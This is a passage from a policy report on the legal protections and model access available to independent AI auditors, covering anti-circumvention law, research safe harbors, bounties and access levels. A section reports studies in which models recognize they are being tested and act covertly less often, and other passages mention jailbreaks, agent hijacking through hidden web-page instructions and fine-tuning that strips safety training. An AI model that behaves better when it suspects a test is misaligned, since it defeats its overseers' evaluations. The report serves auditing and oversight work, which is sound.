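But courts don't have to follow Perlmutter's reasoning, whereas an exemption would have given researchers a defense that courts had to recognize for three years. Geiger and Chopra point out that a researcher who breaks encryption to study bias, rather than security, probably still violates Section 1201. An example is decrypting a model stored in a phone or a toy to see how it treats different users. Perlmutter left such devices out of her analysis because the exemption's supporters had given no examples of research on them.

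Courts don't have to agree with Perlmutter about chatbots either. The Librarian can grant exemptions, but refusing one because the law probably doesn't apply is not a binding ruling that the conduct is legal. In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Perlmutter's analysis is detailed and draws on earlier cases, so a judge would probably take it seriously. But she hedged throughout and often limited her conclusions to the evidence before her, so a company with better evidence about how its filters work could argue that those conclusions don't apply to it.

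### The round that ends in 2027

Perlmutter invited AI researchers to try again in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was harming their work. Petitions were due August 24, 2026. On October 28 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it had grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The first comments are due December 7, 2026, and the last March 22, 2027. Any resulting exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

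It is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. Gayed names six of the ten classes, which concern captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, and none of those six covers testing AI models. The Copyright Office intends to renew the security research exemption in its current form, so research on bias will remain uncovered unless a new exemption is granted. Meanwhile, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that HackerOne tried a private alternative, launching a voluntary framework in January 2026.

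### Scraping cases test the limits

Companies have recently tried to use Section 1201 against scrapers, which could affect website auditors more than chatbot testers. SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. Google sued it, arguing that evading its anti-scraping system was circumvention.

In July 2026 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed Google's DMCA complaint against SerpApi. Southern (2026), in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, reports her view that blocking scrapers from public search results doesn't by itself make scraping them circumvention. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* adds that Google had not plausibly alleged that its system operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose content appeared in its results. Novaknown's *Judge Throws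 Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that Google added licensing terms to its complaint in August, but the judge dismissed what remained of the case on November 9.

A federal judge in Manhattan has been more receptive to a similar claim. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity over Reddit posts that SerpApi had copied from Google's search results. Mike Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, called the lawsuit an attack on the open web, because Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and SerpApi was scraping Google rather than Reddit. But on July 31, 2026, the judge let most of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Reddit could still lose, but SerpApi has to keep paying for its defense in the meantime.

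Writing for the EFF, Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that Reddit's case threatens researchers and journalists who use automated tools to study the web. The risk seems greatest for auditors who disguise their scrapers to get past a platform's blocks, as SerpApi did. Auditors who collect pages openly or ask volunteers to share what they see face less risk.

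Google's defeat gives chatbot auditors only limited reassurance. Google was protecting other people's content, so it had trouble showing that the owners had authorized its access control. An AI company protecting its own software or hidden instructions wouldn't have that problem, though it would still have to show that the auditor circumvented a real access control.

### The housing researcher and Section 1201

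On the Register's reasoning, the hypothetical housing researcher didn't break a digital lock. She used the chatbot in the ordinary way to ask her matched questions about where to rent. If her script hit a rate limit and slowed down, it complied with the limit. Her requests for a discriminatory ad and for insults may have got past the guardrails, but the model wrote its answers from scratch.

Her second account is her most serious problem under the CFAA, but it is probably not a problem under Section 1201, because she registered it herself and logged in with its real password. She would have been at greater legal risk if she had broken into a suspended account or extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions to find out whether they mentioned race.

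Suppose a court rejected the Register's view of guardrails and counted each prompt asking for forbidden material as a separate act of circumvention. If 500 of the researcher's 10,000 prompts did so, she would owe $100,000 at the normal minimum of $200 an act, even if the company had lost nothing. That outcome is unlikely, but a university's lawyers might still hesitate to approve her study without an exemption.

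## Safe harbors: promises not to sue or suspend researchers

A university's lawyers would worry less about an audit if the company being audited had promised in advance not to sue. Most of the legal claims that threaten auditors belong to the companies they test, and a company can waive its claims without waiting for Congress or a court. Software companies have long made such promises to people who look for security flaws. Since 2018, lawyers and researchers have tried to extend these promises, first to audits of social networks and then to tests of AI models.

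### What a safe harbor does

A safe harbor protects people from a particular penalty as long as they follow set rules. A legal safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits or, if a legislature or prosecutor grants it, from prosecution. In a technical safe harbor, the company promises either not to suspend researchers' accounts or to restore suspended accounts on appeal.

A safe harbor only stops a company from punishing an auditor for what she does with the access she already has. It gives her no money, data or deeper view of the model. Bug bounties and researcher programs offer money, credits or special access, though a bounty's rules often include a legal safe harbor for people who look for flaws. A legal right of access obliges the company to open up a system or hand over data.

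Safe harbors for researchers come from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's website has little reason to report it if the company could use the report as evidence against them. Many companies therefore publish a disclosure policy with rules for outsiders who find and report flaws, and promise not to sue anyone who follows it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for "accidental or good faith violations" of its bug bounty rules. It also relaxes its other site policies for this research and won't give a researcher's name to a third party without written permission.

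### The Knight Institute's bill for platform research

In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to let journalists and researchers scrape its site and open tester accounts for investigations that served the public and respected users' privacy. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, claiming that it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses. In January 2022 the Institute published *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, by Alex Abdo and four co-authors, which included a draft federal law that would no longer leave this decision to the platforms.

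The draft bars civil claims and criminal charges against people who collect information from a platform for a journalism or research project meant to inform the public about matters of public concern. To qualify, they can't use the information for any other purpose or give it to a government body. They must take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy and to avoid misleading users with research accounts, and they can't materially burden the platform's technical operation.

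Scraping, donated data and research accounts qualify only when used to collect certain kinds of information. These include ads, what the platform tells users about how advertisers targeted them, and publicly available posts, even those that require a login. The Federal Trade Commission would have 180 days to complete the definitions, and could add other kinds of information if collecting them wouldn't unduly burden privacy.

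This protection covers projects rather than people, so anyone could use it. Abdo and his co-authors pointed out that people without formal credentials do much useful research, and that "journalist" is hard to define. They thought that letting platforms or the government decide who qualifies would undermine the protection, and that a narrow definition might violate the First Amendment.

They answered Facebook's objection by pointing to laws that already separate good uses of sensitive data from bad ones. Congress lets researchers use medical records, for example, mostly with patients' consent but sometimes without it. Under the draft, platforms could still sue commercial scrapers and build technical barriers against everyone, but a researcher who met the conditions would keep her protection even if she got past a barrier.

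The draft would protect a project like New York University's Ad Observatory from a lawsuit, but it would not have stopped Facebook from disabling the researchers' accounts.

Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar put the Knight First Amendment Institute's draft safe harbor almost word for word into a draft of their Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Coons later introduced a version with Senator Bill Cassidy that also had a research safe harbor, according to the Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The Institute's draft would do little for chatbot auditors because it defines a platform as a service for public interactions between users, and a conversation with a chatbot is private.

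### The 2024 proposal for AI models

Longpre and colleagues adapted the idea to generative AI in March 2024. They asked companies to make voluntary commitments, which didn't require Congress to act. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to a June 2024 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists.

DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests. The first is for a legal safe harbor to "indemnify" good-faith research on safety, security and trustworthiness. The second is for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, which would protect those who followed the rules from suspension. Indemnifying someone usually means covering their losses, but the clauses in the paper promise less.

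Under the paper's legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. Covering threats matters because a lawyer's letter can end a project without a lawsuit. The company would also treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, which would remove the basis for a hacking claim. It would not bring Section 1201 claims for bypassing technical protections, and it would waive, for that research only, any terms of service that forbade it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that she had acted in good faith.

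The technical safe harbor would commit the company to making "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith. The company would not limit research because the results might hurt its interests. It would run an access program with independent and timely review of proposals, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized. "All reasonable efforts" is weaker than the flat promise not to sue, perhaps because automated monitoring will always make some mistakes.

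In return, researchers would test only systems the policy covers and promptly report what they find. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law. They could not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade users' privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report the problem at once and delete their copies.

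Both safe harbors would cover research on any system behavior, including outputs that the usage policy forbids. Longpre and colleagues borrowed the Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith security research and widened it to include other unwanted behavior. A test for racial bias would therefore qualify without anyone arguing that bias is a security flaw.

### Approval in advance or appeal afterwards

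A company has months to decide whether to sue, but its monitoring system may flag an account within minutes. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to keep that system from shutting out researchers.

One method is to let trusted outside bodies, such as universities and non-profits, approve researchers in advance. Each body would receive its own API keys, authorize its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse the company traced to those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. This method spreads the work of checking applicants, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company could choose only a few partners or leave out its critics. They suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares AI companies' resources with researchers, help choose the partners.

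The other option is to let the company suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a fair appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The company would publish its criteria and the outcomes so that outsiders could see whether it was blocking legitimate work.

Longpre and colleagues also sketched a combination of the two. Before starting, a researcher would register her name, API key, institution, timeline and the forbidden topics she planned to test. If the company's system later flagged her account, staff would look for her registration and could suspend her if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether she belonged to a recognized institution, whether her prompts matched her plan, and whether she had broken the disclosure policy. If the company still had concerns, it could suspend the account and contact her supervisor, and she could then appeal under a fixed timetable, such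 as 30 days.

The registration scheme would probably work well for a doctoral student at a large university. It would not have helped Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney, unless an approved institution had sponsored him. The scheme requires credentials, which the Knight Institute had deliberately avoided asking for.

Registration also gives the company advance notice of the test. A company that knows which API key belongs to an auditor could in principle treat that key differently from a customer's. An appeal carries less of that risk, but the researcher can lose weeks of data.

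### Who decides what counts as good faith

In both the 2022 and 2024 proposals, legal protection depends on what a researcher did, which a court judges afterwards if the company sues. Nobody has to identify attackers in advance, because people who misuse what they collect lose their protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same approach for auditors. If a dispute arose, they would have to show that they had followed set practices.

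Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith under their security policies. A company with that discretion can withdraw its promise after seeing an embarrassing result, which is when the researcher most needs protection.

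If compliance is judged only afterwards, the researcher has to decide for herself whether she meets the conditions, and under the Knight draft she would have to prove it in court. That could take years, as the case between X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate has. A safe harbor gives an auditor a better defense, but she may still be sued. A short, specific list of duties would help more than a general appeal to good faith, because she could keep records showing that she had met each one.

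### Hard cases

A legal safe harbor gives little to an attacker who poses as a researcher. He loses it as soon as he uses the output to hurt someone, and the threat of a suit for breach of contract probably wasn't deterring him anyway. A technical safe harbor is riskier, because if the company leaves his account open while it investigates, he may get what he wants before anyone decides that he was lying. Longpre and colleagues thought that registration and checks with an applicant's department would stop most such people. They also said that the objections to their proposal needed more study, with evidence on how safe harbors affect misuse. For biological weapons, where one good answer could be enough to enable an attack, approval in advance seems much safer than an appeal afterward.

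Some outputs are illegal to generate, whatever the reason. The clearest example is sexual imagery of children, which a tester could produce while checking whether an image model's filters work. A company can promise not to sue the tester, but that promise doesn't protect the tester from criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors in criminal law. Until a legislature or prosecutor provides a safe harbor, an independent auditor can't safely run this test, even if the company would welcome the results.

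A researcher might also publish a dangerous finding too early, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several models. The duty to report first and wait is meant to prevent this, and a researcher who ignores it loses the protection. But a company could use the same duty to hide bad news. A fixed deadline limits that, as long as the company can't keep extending it. A delay also makes less sense for some findings. Telling the public that a chatbot steers tenants by ethnicity doesn't help anyone attack it, and waiting 90 days could leave more tenants with bad advice.

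A rival company might claim to be doing research while it copies the model. The Knight draft would exclude this because researchers may use what they collect only to inform the public. The 2024 proposal requires researchers to use their findings primarily to promote security or safety, which would exclude training a competing model on the answers. A harder case is a rival that runs an honest safety test and publishes the results because they make its own product look better. The wording suggests that such a test could qualify, and it probably should, since the public can use an accurate result whoever paid for it.

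*Frontier AI Auditing* raises a different worry, that safe harbors could create a "liability gap". If the law protected both a developer and its auditor, someone harmed by a model that had passed an audit might have nobody to sue. The risk is greater when an auditor certifies a model as safe than when a researcher only publishes its faults. A developer's promise not to sue a researcher also would not stop a victim from suing.

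### What the companies changed

In January 2024, after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged this the closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies they surveyed, though they couldn't tell exactly which activities it covered. The word "academic" seems to exclude journalists. Longpre and colleagues also emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy but received no reply. OpenAI's current ban on "unsolicited safety testing" makes it even harder to tell what research it allows.

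The other companies offered less at the time. Meta's safe harbor for Llama 2 covered privacy and security problems, such as extracting the model's training data. Cohere permitted stress testing but made no explicit legal promise, according to a post the Knight First Amendment Institute published with the open letter. Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor.

Several leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The Federation of American Scientists memo found almost a year later that few had done so. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reported that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it.

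Anthropic's disclosure policy shows why a promise written for security researchers fits auditors badly. Johnson reported in January 2026 that the policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and that Anthropic expects researchers to do no more than they need to prove that one exists. A security researcher may need only one working example, but an auditor who wants to measure bias needs thousands of answers. Anthropic also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw without notifying the company, although it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

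### Reporting one flaw to many companies

Most safe harbors require researchers to report the flaws they find, but researchers often don't know whom to tell. A prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may also work on its competitors, and each company has its own reporting form. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports that researchers could share across the industry.

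Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *FLARE-AI* with a survey of 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, an option that matters to anyone who fears retaliation. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven fields, and the longest, from the non-profit research organization MITRE, had 53. Only one system gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, and child-safety experts warned the team that people could spread illegal images by attaching them to a report.

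The team also consulted 49 people at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and built its own reporting form. A researcher can fill it in once and send the report to several developers, coordinators and public databases, or download the report and send it herself. Researchers can use it to report any flaw that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so biased housing advice would count.

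A shared form makes it easier for a researcher to meet the duty to report, and a dated copy could help her prove later that she did. But the form doesn't bar any recipient from suing her. It could even increase her legal risk, because she might send evidence of her methods to five companies when only one has offered her a safe harbor.

### HackerOne's standard wording

In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne launched a safe harbor for AI research that closely resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and not to sue or report researchers, even for bypassing technical protections. It also promises to speak up for them if a third party sues. The statement's definition of AI research includes tests for an "unintended outcome", which is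 broad enough to cover bias.

The statement names some conduct that may fall outside good faith, such as withholding findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build a competing product. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which explains the terms, says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and cannot remove the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle disputes that remain, so they could end up in court.

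Three limits reduce its value to independent auditors. It does not directly address account suspension, though a company that has waived a rule would find it awkward to suspend someone for breaking that rule. It applies to research that someone reports to the company while its program is active, so it is unclear whether it covers a study that found no flaw and led to no report. It also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A property website could authorize tests of its own chatbot, but if the chatbot ran on another developer's model, the website's promise would not bind that developer.

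Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the AI framework, although it listed Anthropic among its customers (HackerOne, 2026). Johnson reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own security research programs.

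### Bounties for safety flaws

AI companies have expanded bounties more readily than safe harbors. OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) describes a public safety bounty, opened in March 2026, that mainly covers AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. An attack that hijacks a user's agent through a hidden instruction on a web page, for example, must work at least half the time to qualify. SecurityWeek reports that rewards reach $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion.

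The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI handles some of them through private programs, including one for prompts that broadly defeat its protections against biological misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled that program's top reward to $50,000, according to *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable for instructions on making a pathogen, but the agreement also keeps researchers from freely telling the public how well the safeguards held up.

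A bounty directs outsiders to flaws that a company wants to fix. It doesn't reward them for investigating subjects the company would rather not discuss, which may be what interests an independent auditor.

### A European promise not to retaliate

The broadest written commitment by frontier developers is the EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which gives companies a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about five to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

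*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) bars companies that follow it from taking "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

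This promise covers both lawsuits and suspensions, and its deadline is much shorter than the usual 90 days. But it appears in a passage about evaluators whom the company gives free access after assessing their applications, and it concerns large-scale "systemic" risks. Someone who opens an ordinary account to study rental advice probably can't rely on it.

Companies can also make similar promises in individual contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests including a safe harbor in the agreement with an evaluator who works inside a company, but notes that this could make agreements slower and more expensive to negotiate. These promises don't protect auditors who have no agreement with the company.

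As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have adopted both the legal and the account protections in the 2024 proposal for everyone who follows the rules. Promises not to sue have spread further than protection from suspension, even though suspension is the more common threat. One likely reason is that companies give up very little by promising not to sue, since they would rarely have sued anyway. Protecting accounts requires them to have staff review appeals and to let some strangers keep sending alarming prompts.

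### What a safe harbor would do for the housing researcher

If the chatbot's developer had adopted the 2024 proposal, it would have waived its rule against scripts so that the researcher could use them to ask her matched questions about where to rent. She could also have requested a discriminatory ad and insults, since the proposal covers outputs that the usage policy forbids. The company could not have accused her of hacking for any of this as long as she followed its disclosure policy.

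She could have registered her study through her university and listed discrimination among the topics she planned to test. When the monitoring system flagged her account, staff would have found a plan that matched her prompts. If she hadn't registered, the company could still have suspended her, but she would have had an appeal with a deadline and much less reason to open a second account. The proposal doesn't say whether it protects someone who returns under another email address after a ban, and the company would argue that she had bypassed the process designed for her.

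Her more basic mistake was publishing her findings without telling the company first, which broke the duty to report promptly and wait for the agreed period. That alone could have made her lose the legal protection, even for the harmless questions about rent. HackerOne's statement wouldn't have helped her either, because it covers research that people report to the company.

OpenAI's safety bounty would probably not have paid her for reporting biased advice or insults. But it covers ways of evading suspensions, so OpenAI might have been more interested in how she regained access than in what the chatbot told her about rent.

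## How much of the model an auditor can see

Even if the chatbot's developer promised never to sue the housing researcher or close her account, she would see only what any customer sees. With this black-box access, she could prove that a fault exists, but showing that none exists is much harder.

If an auditor sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts chosen at random from real conversations and gets no dangerous answers, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 10,000 answers are dangerous. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could still give almost 3,000 dangerous answers daily. Outsiders can rarely sample real conversations, so their results usually support weaker conclusions. Random prompts are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could find.

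### Seven kinds of access

Grey-box access is the range of partial views between black-box access and white-box access, which opens up the model's internal workings. Researchers draw the boundaries differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places the right to train a model further close to white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box. Describing what each kind of access allows is therefore clearer than relying on the labels.

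An auditor who sees only outputs can establish how a system responded to particular prompts, but not why. If a chatbot refuses to discuss one neighborhood, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter.

Some interfaces also show probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a score, z. The system converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum covers all possible tokens and T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about renting in a certain district 52% of the time for one name and 49% for another. An auditor who sees only the answers would need about 2,200 replies for each name for that gap to be twice its standard error. An auditor who sees the probabilities needs only one query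 for each name. But the probabilities don't explain why the answers differ, and they are less useful for a long answer, whose meaning depends on many tokens together.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Companies may show customers only a summary of it. The full text can help an auditor tell whether a model can't do a task or is holding back. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, for example, the reasoning might show that it had worked out the right answer first. However, a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer.

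A version of a model without the training to refuse harmful requests is often called a helpful-only model. Auditors can use it to estimate how much the model could help someone build a weapon if its safeguards failed, which they can't learn from the public version's refusals. They also need the public version to test how well its safeguards work.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor can repeat that experiment to see what someone who stole the model, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could do with it. The result can be ambiguous because the extra training may have taught the model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had.

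An auditor with access to a model's weights and internal activity can read its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. She can also read its gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the result. Software can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, including strings of gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. Even this level of access doesn't show how people use the product or whom it harms.

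Documents about training and internal tests give auditors some information they can't get from the model itself. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child sexual abuse material that others had overlooked. Documents also prevent false explanations. One researcher tried to explain a model's behavior by a training method, but sources later told him the developer hadn't used it. But documents describe only what the company did and recorded, so an auditor still has to test the model.

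### What researchers needed in 2023

A company can provide deeper access through a controlled interface designed to stop people from copying or misusing the model, an approach called structured access. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early case for the idea, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than paying customers get.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out which kinds of access researchers needed. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied only the company's own models. Academics relied mostly on open models. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that they often chose projects based on the access they had.

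For many tests of behavior, though, auditors at the time needed only prompts and answers. One interviewee said plenty of "low-hanging fruit" remained in such testing. Another was fairly confident that no method of interpreting a model's internal workings was mature enough to support firm claims about safety.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API that would show the model's output probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available and tell researchers which model they were using. Only trusted researchers would get the most sensitive access, and a board independent of the company's own research might choose them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommended a program with an independent mediator.

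### The argument against black-box audits

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that audits based only on outputs are too weak to support the trust that governments and the public might place in them. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An audit that misses serious problems may do harm by discouraging further scrutiny.

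Testing for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows the advantage of looking inside the model. An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can only collect answers and look for a pattern. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't using that information.

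A professional auditor of algorithms disputed the paper point by point in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The auditor's main objection was that an audit should establish whether a system harms people and leave finding the cause to the engineers who fix it. In the auditor's view, an algorithm's internal reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. The auditor also rejected the claim that black-box audits depend on guessing at inputs, because the audits in question used all the available historical data on how a system had treated real people.

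Records of past decisions work well for auditing a hiring or lending algorithm that has already made thousands of them. But auditors get those records from the companies, sometimes because a regulator insisted. Casper and colleagues would call much of this "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company built and deployed a system. An independent auditor of a chatbot has no such records. Past conversations also can't establish what a new model would do for someone trying to make a pathogen.

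The case for white-box access also depends on how well white-box tools work. They seem most useful for finding attacks. Yet Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit without the company's help.

Tools for interpreting a model are less reliable, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. In their sycophancy example, the classifier might fail to detect the user's politics in the model because it was badly designed. If it succeeded, that would show only that the model contained this information, and the auditor would still have to check whether it affected the model's answers.

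*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and argues that it has advantages. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' more modest conclusion that auditors should always report what access they had. Whether auditors need more access depends on whether they want to prove that a fault exists or rule one out.

### Models that recognize a test

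By 2026, auditors had a new reason to look inside models, because some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research tests frontier models for signs that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models' ability to recognize tests makes black-box tests for deception increasingly unreliable.

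In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages that speculated about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A customer can't run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through.

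An auditor who reads a model's reasoning may still miss signs of test awareness. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, in both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehavior became somewhat more common.

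Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to receive, at a minimum, the full chain of thought, fine-tuning rights, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants them to be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests if the company can. More generally, Apollo says outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

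Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from these changes. The o3 experiment is still persuasive, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning directly and its behavior changed too. Even with the inserted passages, o3 acted covertly 18.6% of the time, so a black-box test, which has no internal access, would have found the problem but understated it. Apollo's advice to assume that test awareness always affects black-box results goes further than these figures support.

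### Three access levels

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators of the most advanced models "appropriate" access, but doesn't define that term precisely. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to fill that gap. Each level includes all the access in the one before it. The levels apply to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and are separate from the assurance levels proposed for hired audits.

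| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and answers before release, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, versions from different stages of training, ability to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward goals the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
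| Training | Topics left out, risky topics included, subjects covered by safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the company selected them |
| Deployment | Hidden instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data access | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal tests | Company's statements about its results | Detailed description of its methods | Full reports and transcripts |
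| Safeguards | List of safeguards, filter design and performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and low-risk models, the middle level for large jumps in capability, and the highest when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

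Even the lowest level gives far more access than an ordinary account, and companies have not always provided it. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Parts of the middle level of access had precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues judged this level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. The researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

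Deeper access can partly make up for limited time, since an evaluator who sees the model's output probabilities needs fewer repeated prompts. But some faults are very hard to find from outside, however long the test lasts, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears.

The levels are useful terms, but they rest on uncertain judgments. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information about what companies had provided, and they accept that others could read the Code differently. The definitions of the levels have also begun to vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but moves the full chain of thought and the hidden instructions from the first to the second. A company could therefore promise "Level 1 access" and withhold the chain of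 thought that an evaluator expected.

### Keeping the model secure

Companies worry that an auditor with deep access could leak the model or let someone else steal it. Hurel and colleagues studied this risk for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts and rated how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords.

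Hurel and colleagues found the greatest risk in letting evaluators change a model's internal workings, because someone could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Sending prompts was among the least risky types of access overall, but they rated it a high risk for jailbreaks and a medium risk for theft, since a rival can train a copy on a model's answers. Companies already accept those risks from every paying customer. The ratings are expert judgments that the researchers call indicative, and some of the threats remain hypothetical.

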